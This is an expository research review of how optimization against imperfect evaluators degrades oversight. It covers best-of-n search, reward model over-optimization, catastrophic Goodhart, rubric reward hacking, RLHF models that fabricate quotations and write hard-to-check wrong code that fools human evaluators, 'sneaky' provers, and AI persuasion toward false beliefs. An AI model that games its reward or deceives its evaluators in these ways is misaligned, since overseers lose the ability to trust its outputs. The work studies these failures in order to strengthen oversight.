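Optimization pressure on an evaluator can vary independently of a model's capability. A very capable model creates none if it was never trained for approval and answers a question only once. But there is a lot of pressure when someone has a much weaker model write a thousand answers and keeps only those the evaluator likes. An expert who would catch most of the capable model's mistakes may still accept one of the weaker model's.

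### Searching for an answer that passes

Suppose a layperson accepts 20% of the wrong answers to some kind of question and an expert accepts 2%. A program generates wrong answers one at a time, shows each to the evaluator and stops as soon as one passes. If every attempt has the same independent chance p of passing, the chance that at least one of n attempts passes is

1 − (1 − p)^n

| Wrong answers tried | Layperson accepts one | Expert accepts one | Difference |
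|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2% | 18 points |
| 10 | 89% | 18% | 71 points |
| 100 | about 100% | 87% | 13 points |
| 1,000 | about 100% | about 100% | about 0 |

The program needs about 3 attempts for an even chance of fooling the layperson and about 34 for the expert, so an error rate ten times lower means about eleven times as many attempts. The lower error rate gives a lot of protection if each attempt is expensive, but very little if a computer can produce a thousand answers in an afternoon.

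As in the Elo model, the difference in percentage points rises and then vanishes. The odds ratio, which stays constant in the Elo model, climbs here from about 12 at one attempt to 37 at ten and keeps growing. An expert can have a very large lead by this measure and still let a wrong answer through 87% of the time.

If p is zero, no amount of search will get a wrong answer accepted. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) gives proof checkers as an example, since they never accept an invalid proof. It is much harder to establish that a person's rate is zero. An expert who rejects all 300 wrong answers in a test could still have a true rate of 1%, and a hundred wrong answers would have a 63% chance of fooling her at least once.

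### How real searches differ from the example

Real attempts are not independent. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves problems from a mathematics benchmark 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would include a right answer for 96% of them. The real figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

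An evaluator's errors can cluster in the same way. Suppose the expert accepts 20% of the wrong answers on a tenth of all questions and none on the rest, so her average is still 2%. Over ten attempts, she is then fooled on 9% of questions instead of 18%, and more attempts can't raise that above 10%. On that tenth of questions, however, she does no better than the layperson.

Shared blind spots also weaken panels of experts. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems fooled at least six of eight model judges. An answer that would fool each of three evaluators 20% of the time passes their majority vote only 10% of the time, but one that would fool each of them 60% of the time passes 65% of the time. A search that keeps whatever passes will tend to collect answers of the second kind. Iyengar found that extra votes from model judges could make the accepted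 answers less reliable on the mathematics problems, though not on GPQA.

The program in the example also has to learn whether each answer passed. At 29 minutes per answer, the median for clinicians in *FindTheFlaws*, a human expert would need about 48 hours to judge a hundred answers, and she would probably become suspicious long before finishing. Developers usually search against a reward model instead, so the search finds the reward model's errors, and the expert may share only some of them. But if an expert explains each rejection, the next attempt can fix the fault she named, which makes the search more efficient than the formula implies.

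Finally, the program in the example produced only wrong answers, whereas real models also produce right ones, which usually pass more easily. Iyengar derives a formula for this case. If a share r of the attempts is right and the evaluator accepts right answers with chance t and wrong ones with chance p, then

share of accepted answers that are right = rt / (rt + (1 − r)p)

This formula doesn't include the number of attempts. On any one question, more attempts make it more likely that some answer passes, but they don't change how much the evaluator can trust that answer. The table assumes that both evaluators accept every right answer.

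| Share of attempts that are right | Accepted answers that are right, layperson | Accepted answers that are right, expert |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 88% | 99% |
| 10% | 36% | 85% |
| 1% | 5% | 34% |

The expert does only slightly better than the layperson on questions the model usually gets right. She does much better on the hardest questions, but two-thirds of the answers she accepts there are wrong.

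When a search covers both easy and hard questions, running it for longer lowers the quality of the answers that pass the evaluator. Stroebl and colleagues had models write up to 200 programs per task. They used a benchmark's ordinary tests as the evaluator and a much larger set of tests to determine which programs were correct. The models passed the easy tasks within a few attempts, so further attempts went to the hard tasks, where a passing program was more likely to be wrong. If a wrong program did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, it was best to stop after five attempts or fewer for all four models compared.

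A model's capability also matters, in two opposite ways. Stroebl and colleagues found that, among programs that passed the tests, those written by weaker models were more often wrong. Iyengar looked only at wrong programs and found that those written by more capable models passed more often. Both can be true because more capable models write fewer wrong programs, even though the wrong ones they write are more likely to pass. When the evaluator gives a score instead of a verdict, Iyengar attributes the higher pass rate to the passing mark, so raising the mark for more capable models might undo it.

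### Over-optimization of reward models

Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect for the reward models used in RLHF. Because human ratings would have cost too much, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preference labels. They then optimized language models from the GPT-3 family against these smaller models, either by picking the highest-scoring of up to 60,000 answers or by reinforcement learning.

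As optimization continued, the smaller reward model's scores kept rising, but the true score rose at first and then fell. Over-optimization means continuing to optimize a stand-in measure after performance on the true goal has stopped improving.

Gao and colleagues measured pressure by the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the optimized model's outputs have shifted from the original model's. For the best of n answers, it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, so it grows only with the logarithm of the number of answers. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the true score follows these curves:

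- picking the best of n answers: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The number α governs the initial gain and β governs the decline. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the true score peaks with a gain of 1 when the search picks the best of about 150 answers. If β is 0.2 instead, it peaks with a gain of 1.25 at about 1,400 answers. With a slightly more robust reward model, the search can therefore cover nearly ten times as many answers before the true score starts to fall, but the peak gain is only a quarter larger.

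In the real experiments, β fell smoothly as reward models grew, so the decline started later and was more gradual. More training data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

The researchers also optimized two language models, with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, against the same reward model. The true score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between the reward model's score and the true score was about equally large. Under equal optimization pressure, the more capable model therefore exploited the reward model no more than the weaker one did. Of these experiments, this one most clearly separates the effect of optimization pressure from that of capability, though two model sizes are too few to establish a trend.

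*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how the peak depends on the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of raters. In their theory, the best possible gain grows with the square root of either the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Going from 500 comparisons to 250,000 doubles that logarithm, which raises the limit set by the comparisons by only about 41%.

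Their experiments, with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, closely matched this. The growth kept the same form when random noise reversed a third of the preferences. This suggests that many ratings from laypeople can make up for careless mistakes. They can't make up for an error that nearly all laypeople make, and an expert's ratings would be worth paying for in that case.

### Why an expert is not just a larger reward model

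The experiment leaves out the kind of mistakes an expert makes, so its larger and smaller reward models can't simply stand in for an expert and a layperson. Both models are imperfect judges, and the larger one withstands more optimization, but the experiment defined the truth as whatever the simulated raters preferred. Gao and colleagues point out that this excludes the mistakes real raters make, such as choosing answers that only appear to meet their wishes.

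Experts also learn differently. The larger reward model learned from the same sort of comparisons as the smaller one, while a physician also knows what has happened to patients. Gao and colleagues suspect that true scores fell mostly because optimization led to outputs unlike any in the reward model's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may score them higher even where length no longer helps. An expert might find such an answer odd and reject it. Experts can also become wary after a few strange answers or tired after many, whereas the reward models did not change during optimization.

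The experiment is too optimistic because the language models of 2022 were too weak to manipulate an evaluator deliberately. Gao and colleagues warn that their curves may break down once models can. We therefore can't use the curves to predict how much optimization an expert would withstand, but they do show that a better evaluator can delay and soften the decline without preventing it.

Developers can collect fresh expert ratings during training and use them to retrain the reward model. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing the optimization into k such rounds adds βd log k to the final true score. Fresh ratings correct the reward model where it departs from the expert's judgment, but they don't correct the expert's own errors.

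Experts can also write down their knowledge as grading criteria. In rubric-based training, a model checks each answer against a list of criteria, and the reward is the share of criteria met, weighted by importance. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes training a small open model on HealthBench, whose grading criteria physicians helped write. The reward from a GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.4-mini judge rose while a panel of three stronger models gave the answers lower scores. The judge sometimes gave high marks for a criterion when the answer contained none of the required information. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports the same rise and decline as Gao and colleagues' curves on tasks unlike those the model was trained on.

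Rubrics can also fail to capture what experts are best at. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that 90.2% of the weight in a large collection of rubrics rewarded answers for including something, while only 8.6% depended on whether the answer was correct or avoided certain faults. After training, the model met 42.5% of the criteria for inclusion, up from 27.6%, but its score on correctness and faults fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. A physician reading the same answers might have noticed the faults that had little effect on the reward.

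### Rare errors and extreme scores

When a model is optimized very hard against an evaluator, her usefulness depends less on her typical error than on her rarest and largest errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats an evaluator's score as the sum of an answer's true quality and an error. Optimization can raise the score through either part, but most of the increase will come from the part that is more likely to take extreme values.

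An error is light-tailed if larger values become rarer at least exponentially fast, as in a bell curve. It is heavy-tailed if they become rarer more slowly, as with returns in financial markets, where huge gains and losses are unusual but much more common than a bell curve would predict.

Suppose true quality follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a search finds an answer that scores 10. If a layperson's errors follow the same bell curve and are independent of quality, the answer's expected quality is 5. If an expert whose errors are half as large gives that score, it is 8. Expected quality keeps rising with the score for both evaluators, and the expert's lead grows as well.

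Now suppose the errors are heavy-tailed. The layperson overrates one answer in 1,000 by 10 points or more, and the expert overrates one in 10,000 by that much. Answers that deserve a 10 are so rare that when either evaluator gives a 10, the score is almost always an error and the answer is about average. The expert's lower error rate only makes the search take about ten times as long to find an overrated answer. Her advantage is therefore temporary, whereas it lasts when errors are light-tailed.

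Developers often penalize a model for drifting too far from its original outputs, measured by KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty is unreliable when the evaluator's errors are heavy-tailed. An output that scores a million raises the average score by 10 if it appears once in 100,000 answers, and such a small change in behavior adds very little to the penalty. A model can therefore have an enormous average score and a negligible penalty while being no better than the original. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. They show that such models exist, but not that training would find them.

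The guarantee requires errors to be independent of quality as well as light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues describe an evaluator who judges very good and very bad answers perfectly but makes light-tailed errors on middling ones, equally likely to be too high or too low. Very high scores then go mostly to overrated middling answers, because excellent answers with the same score are far rarer. Searching harder for high scores therefore never raises quality above the middling range.

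Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, worked out further cases in which error depends on quality. If both follow bell curves and quality varies more than error does, quality keeps rising under optimization. But in an example where errors are heavy-tailed and tend to be largest on the worst answers, optimization drives quality to its minimum. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) similarly describes optimization going from useful to useless to harmful as the tail of the error gets heavier relative to that of the goal.

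Kwa and colleagues also examined two real reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, and a targeted search for extreme scores in the larger model found none high enough to cause a catastrophe. Gao and colleagues still saw true scores fall, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that reward models' errors in practice depend on quality. Neither study measured the tail of a human expert's errors.

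An expert needs more than a low error rate to withstand unlimited optimization pressure. However high the score, answers she grossly overrates must be rarer than answers that deserve it. No argument, however unusual, can be capable of leading her to rate a dangerous treatment as a breakthrough. She also must not make most of her mistakes on mediocre or bad answers.

Capping the score loosens the requirement on extreme errors, and Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart. A right-or-wrong verdict is capped because the worst possible error is marking a wrong answer as right. But the search example used these verdicts, and a search with a hundred attempts still got past the expert 87% of the time. A cap can also give a good answer and an excellent one the same score.

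That difference may be where expertise is most valuable. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculated what happens when a reward model misjudges only some of the answers. If it ranks the best tenth correctly and misjudges the rest, training with moderate optimization pressure still gives a nearly optimal result. If it misjudges the best answers, results look fine at first but collapse as the pressure grows.

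They also tested this with medical rubrics. GPT-4.1 revised the rubrics by comparing pairs of strong, varied answers. A model trained with the revised rubrics won 34.4% of its comparisons with a reference model, versus 21.7% for a model trained with the original rubrics. GPT-4.1 also judged those comparisons, so the gain may partly reflect its preferences.

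## Whether training on approval produces errors that evaluators miss

A model that exploits its reward model does little harm as long as people can see that the output is bad. One early AI system learned to play a boat game by circling and repeatedly hitting the same target. It scored well, but anyone watching would have seen the problem. Unintended sophistry is more dangerous because the bad output both scores well and looks right to people.

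Wen and colleagues tried to test whether ordinary RLHF produces errors that evaluators miss. Their evaluators missed many more of the model's errors after it was trained, but other researchers have since found problems in the code that suggest the training may not have been ordinary RLHF.

### Judging outputs before and after RLHF

Wen and colleagues chose two tasks for which they could reliably tell whether the model's answer was correct. In the reading task, a model received a QuALITY story, a question and two possible answers, then chose one and argued for it. The wrong answer was the one that had tempted the most people in earlier tests. In the programming task, from the APPS benchmark, the model wrote a program, which counted as correct only if it passed all of the benchmark's tests.

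Both models were small, with 7 billion parameters each. They first learned to imitate existing arguments and programs. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning with one of three rewards:

- For reading, one reward model learned from 8,525 human evaluations of arguments, which came from Khan and colleagues' debate experiment.
- A second reward model for reading learned from 38,716 general comparisons on Chatbot Arena.
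- For programming, there were too few human ratings to train a reward model, so a program earned its reward by passing the two easiest tests. This rule imitated the students who would later judge the programs. Its verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with theirs, almost as high as the students' correlation with one another (0.63).

The evaluators of the reading task were 35 people from the freelance site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. They had three minutes and could see the story. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering, all experienced in Python, evaluated the programs and had ten minutes for each. None of the evaluators knew whether an output came from before or after RLHF, and they earned more for correct verdicts. The researchers dropped 20 other people they had hired after a trial phase, for reasons such as blindly agreeing with the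 model.

| Task and reward | Wrong outputs accepted | Wrong verdicts overall | Rise in approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 6.0 points |
| Reading, general reward | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programming | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | 14.3 points |

The models became more convincing, but their correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. By the Elo formula, they gained about 170 points against the readers and 136 against the students.

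Evaluators who had merely become more lenient would also have accepted more right outputs. The totals in the table allow a rough check. If correctness stayed exactly the same,

extra wrong outputs accepted = (rise in approval + rise in wrong verdicts) / 2

The rest of the rise in wrong verdicts comes from evaluators rejecting right outputs. For every 100 programs, the students accepted about 14 more wrong ones than before and rejected about as many right ones as before. With the general reward, readers accepted about 8 more wrong answers and rejected one fewer right answer. With the task-specific reward, they accepted 11 more wrong answers and rejected 5 more right ones. Leniency therefore explains very little of the change, and people had become worse at distinguishing right outputs from wrong ones.

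The evaluators kept up their effort. Readers used their full three minutes both times, and students spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds on average, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates rose for between 71% and 90% of the evaluators, depending on the setting, so a few gullible people didn't cause the result. The programming result is statistically the weakest, with ten students and a p-value of 0.049.

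In a further test, the researchers rewarded models for actually being correct. Accuracy rose, and wrong outputs misled people far less often than after training on the imperfect rewards. Reinforcement learning alone therefore didn't produce the effect here, which depended on a reward that wrong outputs could earn.

### How wrong outputs came to look right

One reading question was about what would happen if money were redirected to open-access journals. The model wrongly answered that publishers would have more funds. Before RLHF, it supported this answer with a vague argument about saved subscription money. After RLHF, it fabricated what looked like quotations from the text, with precise figures in billions of dollars, and the evaluator wrote that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct." The figures were also for gains to national economies, not publishers' income,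 which a reader who knew the subject might have noticed.

The models invented evidence before RLHF too, but it was often irrelevant or nonsensical. They also argued for one answer and then switched to the other, which exposed their errors. After RLHF, their arguments were consistent and their fallacies were subtler.

In programming, the students' usual method of writing a few tests became less reliable after RLHF. Wrong programs written before RLHF typically failed a student's first test, but some written after it passed all three to five. In one case, a student rejected a pre-RLHF program that passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but approved a post-RLHF program that passed only 26.8%. The later programs were also harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so students relied even more on their tests. Many students looked first for code that would crash on unusual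 inputs, and the model wrote less of it after RLHF.

An experienced programmer might have tested the code on harder inputs or distrusted it because it was tangled. She would have needed to check it differently, since the students had already put in more effort than before.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the errors without human judgment by using a probe, which is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Probes had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers deliberately trained to write flawed code on a secret cue. The probe did little better than guessing on the RLHF model's programs.

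### A model that could not see the story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reran the reading experiment with the original code and the general reward. At first they got the same pattern, with the reward rising and accuracy falling slightly. But their trained models gave the same answer, always A or always B, to about 98% of the questions.

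The code had cut the stories from an average of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) to fewer than 500. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the remaining text was enough to settle each question, and GPT-4o judged that it was not in 86–88% of cases. In those cases, the model answering the questions could only guess and then argue for its answer.

The reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right without being able to check it. It also lacked the quotation-checking tool from Khan and colleagues' experiment, so an invented quotation could receive as high a reward as a real one. This may explain why the trained model invented quotations so well.

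Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full story, which required Llama 3.1, a newer model that can read longer texts. They also had it reason before answering and changed the reward model's instructions. Accuracy now rose from 49% to 72% during training, although their appendix gives 36% and 70%. The reward hacking, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell, disappeared.

They attribute the reward hacking in this setting entirely to the missing text, but one of their tests contradicts this. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model and the new instructions, accuracy stayed close to chance but didn't fall as the reward rose, so at least one of those two changes must have mattered too. The full story clearly made the model more accurate, but the test doesn't isolate what caused the reward hacking.

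Chandna and colleagues also did not repeat the human study in their rerun, so nobody knows whether the remaining wrong answers became more convincing. If accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and readers' false positive rate still rose from 46.7% to 70.2%, as it did in the original study, readers would accept wrong answers to 20% of all questions instead of 24%. They would be slightly better off overall but much worse at recognizing an error.

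The programming experiment has similar but milder problems. Its code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. The token limit may have led the model to write dense code, which is harder to check. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun this experiment with fixes, but they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect. The programming result is therefore better evidence than the reading result, even though it had only ten evaluators. But its reward was a rule about two easy tests, so it shows what happens when training targets a known weakness in how people check code. Raters at an AI company may have other weaknesses, and a reward model may learn them less exactly.

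### Was this ordinary training?

The critique first appeared on the online forum LessWrong, as *Is the evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" valid?* (2025), with a reply from Wen and colleagues. They say they built flaws into the rewards on purpose, to simulate imperfect supervision. They never instructed or trained the models to deceive people, so they still consider the deception unintended. They say they hid the story from the reward model to mimic real raters, who often have no time to check a long article. They add that popular training software commonly cuts long texts, and that many companies can't afford to train on full texts.

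The reply is reasonable about raters who can't check everything, but less convincing about the model, which had to answer questions about text it hadn't received. Developers who noticed this would normally fix it. The original paper describes the training as a standard RLHF pipeline and contrasts it with earlier work that used "brittle rewards designed to be hacked." It doesn't mention that the stories were cut or that the reward model didn't receive them. In their reply, Wen and colleagues call the study a model organism, meaning a model built to show a problem so that researchers can examine it. That description is fair, but it supports a weaker claim than the paper made.

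The critique doesn't change the human results. People with the story in front of them, and students who could run the code, accepted far more wrong outputs from the model after this training than before it. A judge that couldn't check the reading arguments had rewarded them, and they still convinced people who had three minutes to check. But the study no longer establishes that a developer who trains a model in the usual way will get the same result. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and they say this has already happened in commercial systems optimized for users' feedback.

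Some ordinary training may still resemble the faulty experiment. If a question is too hard for the model to learn to answer correctly even with the full text, and raters can't check the answer, the model can earn the reward only by sounding right. Developers can restore a story's missing text much more easily than they can fix this problem.

### Training solutions to be easy to check

Developers could also reward models for output that people find easy to check. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tests this approach on grade-school mathematics problems. For the study, 75 people made 15,983 judgments, with 45 seconds per solution and no paper or calculator.

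In one study, researchers trained a model only to reach the correct answer. It became very accurate, but it began solving each problem in several ways, and its solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible. People judged these solutions more slowly and less accurately than its earlier ones, especially on problems the model couldn't reliably solve. In Wen and colleagues' study, rewarding true correctness had misled people much less than rewarding approval, but evidently it doesn't guarantee that people can check the output. However, the accuracy figures combine wrongly rejected and wrongly accepted solutions, so people may have rejected sound solutions they couldn't follow rather than accepted wrong ones.

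To make solutions easier to check, Kirchner and colleagues set up a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using problems with known answers. The researchers then instruct the prover to be either helpful or sneaky. Both kinds of prover are rewarded for convincing the verifier, the helpful one with correct solutions and the sneaky one with incorrect solutions. The researchers add these solutions to the next verifier's training data and repeat the game.

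After several rounds, the helpful prover solved more problems than the original model, and people judged its solutions about as accurately as the original model's. The prover was less accurate than the model trained only on correct answers, and the researchers call this loss a legibility tax. They note that having a second model rewrite finished solutions for human readers might avoid some of the loss.

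The sneaky prover's errors became harder to spot. An early wrong solution about a lemonade stand rambled about the meaning of the word "lemonade." A later one, about splitting the cost of paint, was clear and orderly but divided 1,150 by 400 and got 3.25 instead of 2.875, so its answer was that the two roommates needed four gallons instead of three and each owed $100 instead of $75.

In a pilot study with ten people, accuracy on sneaky solutions fell from round to round. But participants saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue or practice may have affected the result. Anyone with a calculator could catch the paint error, so these evaluators lacked time and tools, not expertise.

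Larger verifiers were harder to fool. After the first round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps against a verifier one-hundredth the size of the prover. Against a verifier one-thousandth the size of the prover, two of the three kinds of attack kept succeeding until the fifth round. This fits the idea that a more capable judge withstands more optimization pressure. However, a verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust over the rounds, perhaps because a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a similar model.

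The researchers also tried rewarding the prover for the verifier's approval alone, which is closer to RLHF. They let each round run until fewer than 20% of the prover's answers were right. Retraining the verifier on the resulting solutions generally delayed this drop in accuracy, but people in the pilot did not become noticeably better at judging the prover's solutions.

The main game requires problems with known answers. In medicine or law, experts would have to supply those answers, and they could do so before the model had argued for one. An expert who writes down a diagnosis in advance can still be wrong, but the model's explanation can't have misled her.

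### Testing experts and laypeople on the same training run

None of these experiments measures the expert advantage. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare evaluators of different ability. The students in their study accepted fewer wrong outputs than the readers did, but the two groups had different tasks, tools and amounts of time. Kirchner and colleagues compared several stages of model training, but they used only one group of people and problems that require no expertise.

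The test of experts and laypeople proposed earlier, which mixes in right answers, could use copies of one model saved at several stages of training instead of several different models. For programming, the evaluators might be professionals, students and beginners who know a little Python. They would all judge the same programs under the same conditions, without knowing which stage each program came from. Their false positive rates would be calculated from problems that the model got wrong at every stage.

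The study's rates for students show what to look for. Suppose professionals start with a 200-point Elo lead, close to the most experienced radiologists' lead over the least experienced.

| Possible result | Students accept | Professionals accept |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 12% |
| After training, with professionals as accurate as before | 48% | 12% |
| After training, with the same 200-point lead | 48% | 23% |
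| After training, with no lead left | 48% | 48% |

If professionals keep their 200-point lead, the gap between the groups grows from 18 to 25 percentage points, but professionals also miss almost twice as many errors.

The experiment would have to be large. To distinguish a lead that stays at 200 points from one that drops to 100, each of the two groups would have to make about 550 judgments of wrong programs at each of two stages. At ten minutes per judgment, that is more than 350 hours, not counting judgments of correct programs, compared with 150 hours for Wen and colleagues' whole human study.

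The result would also depend on whose approval the model had trained on. A model that learned to pass students' simple tests might still fail professionals' harder ones, so professionals could seem hard to fool only because the model hadn't trained on their approval. To rule this out, the researchers would need a second model trained on professionals' approval. The programmers in *FindTheFlaws* accepted only 2% of faulty programs, but nobody had trained a model to win their approval.

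## Whether knowledge or intelligence protects against AI persuasion

Professional programmers know more about code than students do, and they may also reason better in general. If they caught more of a model's convincing errors, either difference could be the cause. A developer hiring evaluators would want to know which one matters, since a very intelligent person may know nothing about the subject.

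Studies of persuasion have measured how tens of thousands of people respond when a model argues with them, and they offer some evidence here. But much of this research concerns political opinions, and a person who changes her mind about a policy hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

### Size, training and the number of facts

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults each talk with one of 19 language models, which argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100. The persuasive effect is the difference in average agreement between these people and a control group that had no such conversation.

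Larger models were only slightly more persuasive. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used for training added about 1.6 points. Among models that companies had fine-tuned in their own ways, size was not reliably linked to persuasiveness. Two versions of GPT-4o, presumably the same size but released seven months apart, differed by 3.5 points. According to the fitted trend, a model would need about 160 times the computing power to gain that much from size alone.

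The researchers also optimized models directly for persuasion. They trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would move someone. The persuading model then wrote at least 12 replies at each turn, and the participant saw only the one with the highest score. This raised the effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to 9, making it as persuasive as the older but much stronger GPT-4o, at least on people with no special knowledge of the issue. Commercial models gained only 0.6 points, perhaps because their replies varied too little for selection to help much.

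The most persuasive models were those that supplied the most facts, or what looked like facts. Models told to use evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for those simply told to be persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point. But the instruction to use evidence also made some models less accurate. With it, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% without it. The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion, because a model told to fabricate information made more false claims without persuading more people.

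*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) provides newer estimates from seven models and 19,145 participants. In the first experiment, a conversation with a model about college tuition for illegal immigrants raised support by 20 percentage points on average, while a campaign video raised it by 13.5. An earlier study with an older model had found no significant difference between the two. The video lasted a minute at most and the conversations typically lasted seven turns, so some of the difference may come from longer exposure.

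Chen and colleagues attribute the increase to gains in general capability, but Grok 4 was the least persuasive model overall in their ranking, even though its developer had reported that it scored about twice as high as OpenAI's o3 on a very hard exam. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) found that most tests of persuasion rank more capable models higher. But a high score on one test doesn't guarantee a high score on another, especially when one measures rational argument and the other manipulation. General capability is therefore only a rough guide to how hard a particular model will be to resist.

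### Debating champions against chatbots

A later set of experiments, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared models with skilled human persuaders across 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three experiments, a person or a model tried to persuade a participant to adopt a position on a British policy issue. The models included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Participants did not learn whether their partner was human.

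| Human persuaders | Effect on agreement | Models' lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The 56 debaters, four of them world champions, had chosen the issues themselves and spent about eight paid hours researching them. Most later returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they practiced against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Even then, their improvement was too small to be statistically significant.

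The models' main advantage seems to have been speed. They wrote 294 words per message in under a second, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the models to human speed and length, the models tied with the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

An evaluator who limits how much an adviser can write might therefore be harder to persuade. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues had to do something similar when their critic's objections grew too long for the judge. A word limit would probably also weaken arguments for the right answer, so it would help only if it weakened arguments for wrong answers more.

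In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by 21 pence and professional canvassers by 7 pence, compared with a conversation on an unrelated topic.

In all of these experiments, the experts did the persuading, and they tried to persuade ordinary online participants. A debating champion's skill at winning arguments is different from a physician's skill at noticing a wrong dose, so the results don't show how well an expert evaluator would resist AI persuasion, only that AI models may be more persuasive than the skilled human advocates an evaluator has learned to resist.

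The share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether participants felt that their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). True and false claims were about equally associated with persuasion. These participants could hardly filter out falsehoods. Specialists in the policy being discussed might have recognized some of the false claims, but the study included no group of specialists.

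### Arguing for and against the truth

If the truth is easier to defend than falsehood, evaluators get some protection even without skill. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, warn that if this advantage is weak or missing, more capable models could argue persuasively for almost any position. They suggest testing whether models can persuade people to accept a claim and also to reject it.

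Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) used a quiz in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. Participants answered ten two-option questions covering trivia, optical illusions and forecasts, and the most accurate could earn a bonus. On each question, a human persuader or Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to steer them toward the right or the wrong answer, chosen at random. Human persuaders could also earn bonuses.

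| Persuader | Right answers when steered toward the truth | Right answers when steered away from it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Human | 78.0% | 62.4% |

People who took the quiz alone were right 70.2% of the time. Compared with that baseline, Claude roughly doubled the odds of a right answer when it argued for the truth and roughly halved them when it argued against it, so by this measure arguing for the truth had no clear advantage.

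Knowledge could still protect people under these conditions, even if it didn't make them less responsive to persuasion. Suppose a deceptive model halves everyone's odds of answering correctly. An expert's accuracy would fall from 90% to 82%, and a layperson's from 50% to 33%. The expert would still do better because she started with higher odds. The quiz did not test whether deception lowers everyone's odds by the same factor.

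Claude's lead over human persuaders also shrank by about one point with each question. Liu, Salvi and colleagues suggest that people complied less once Claude's unreliability became apparent. A model that rarely misled its users would give them less reason to become suspicious.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested persuasion with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model then argued for or against it. An automated fact-check rated about nine in ten of the theories false.

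| Model | Rise in belief when arguing for the theory | Fall in belief when arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 13.6 points | 12.1 points |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 points | 12.9 points |
| Standard GPT-4o with an instruction to be truthful | 4.6 points | 11.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 points | 17.1 points |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 points | 18.5 points |
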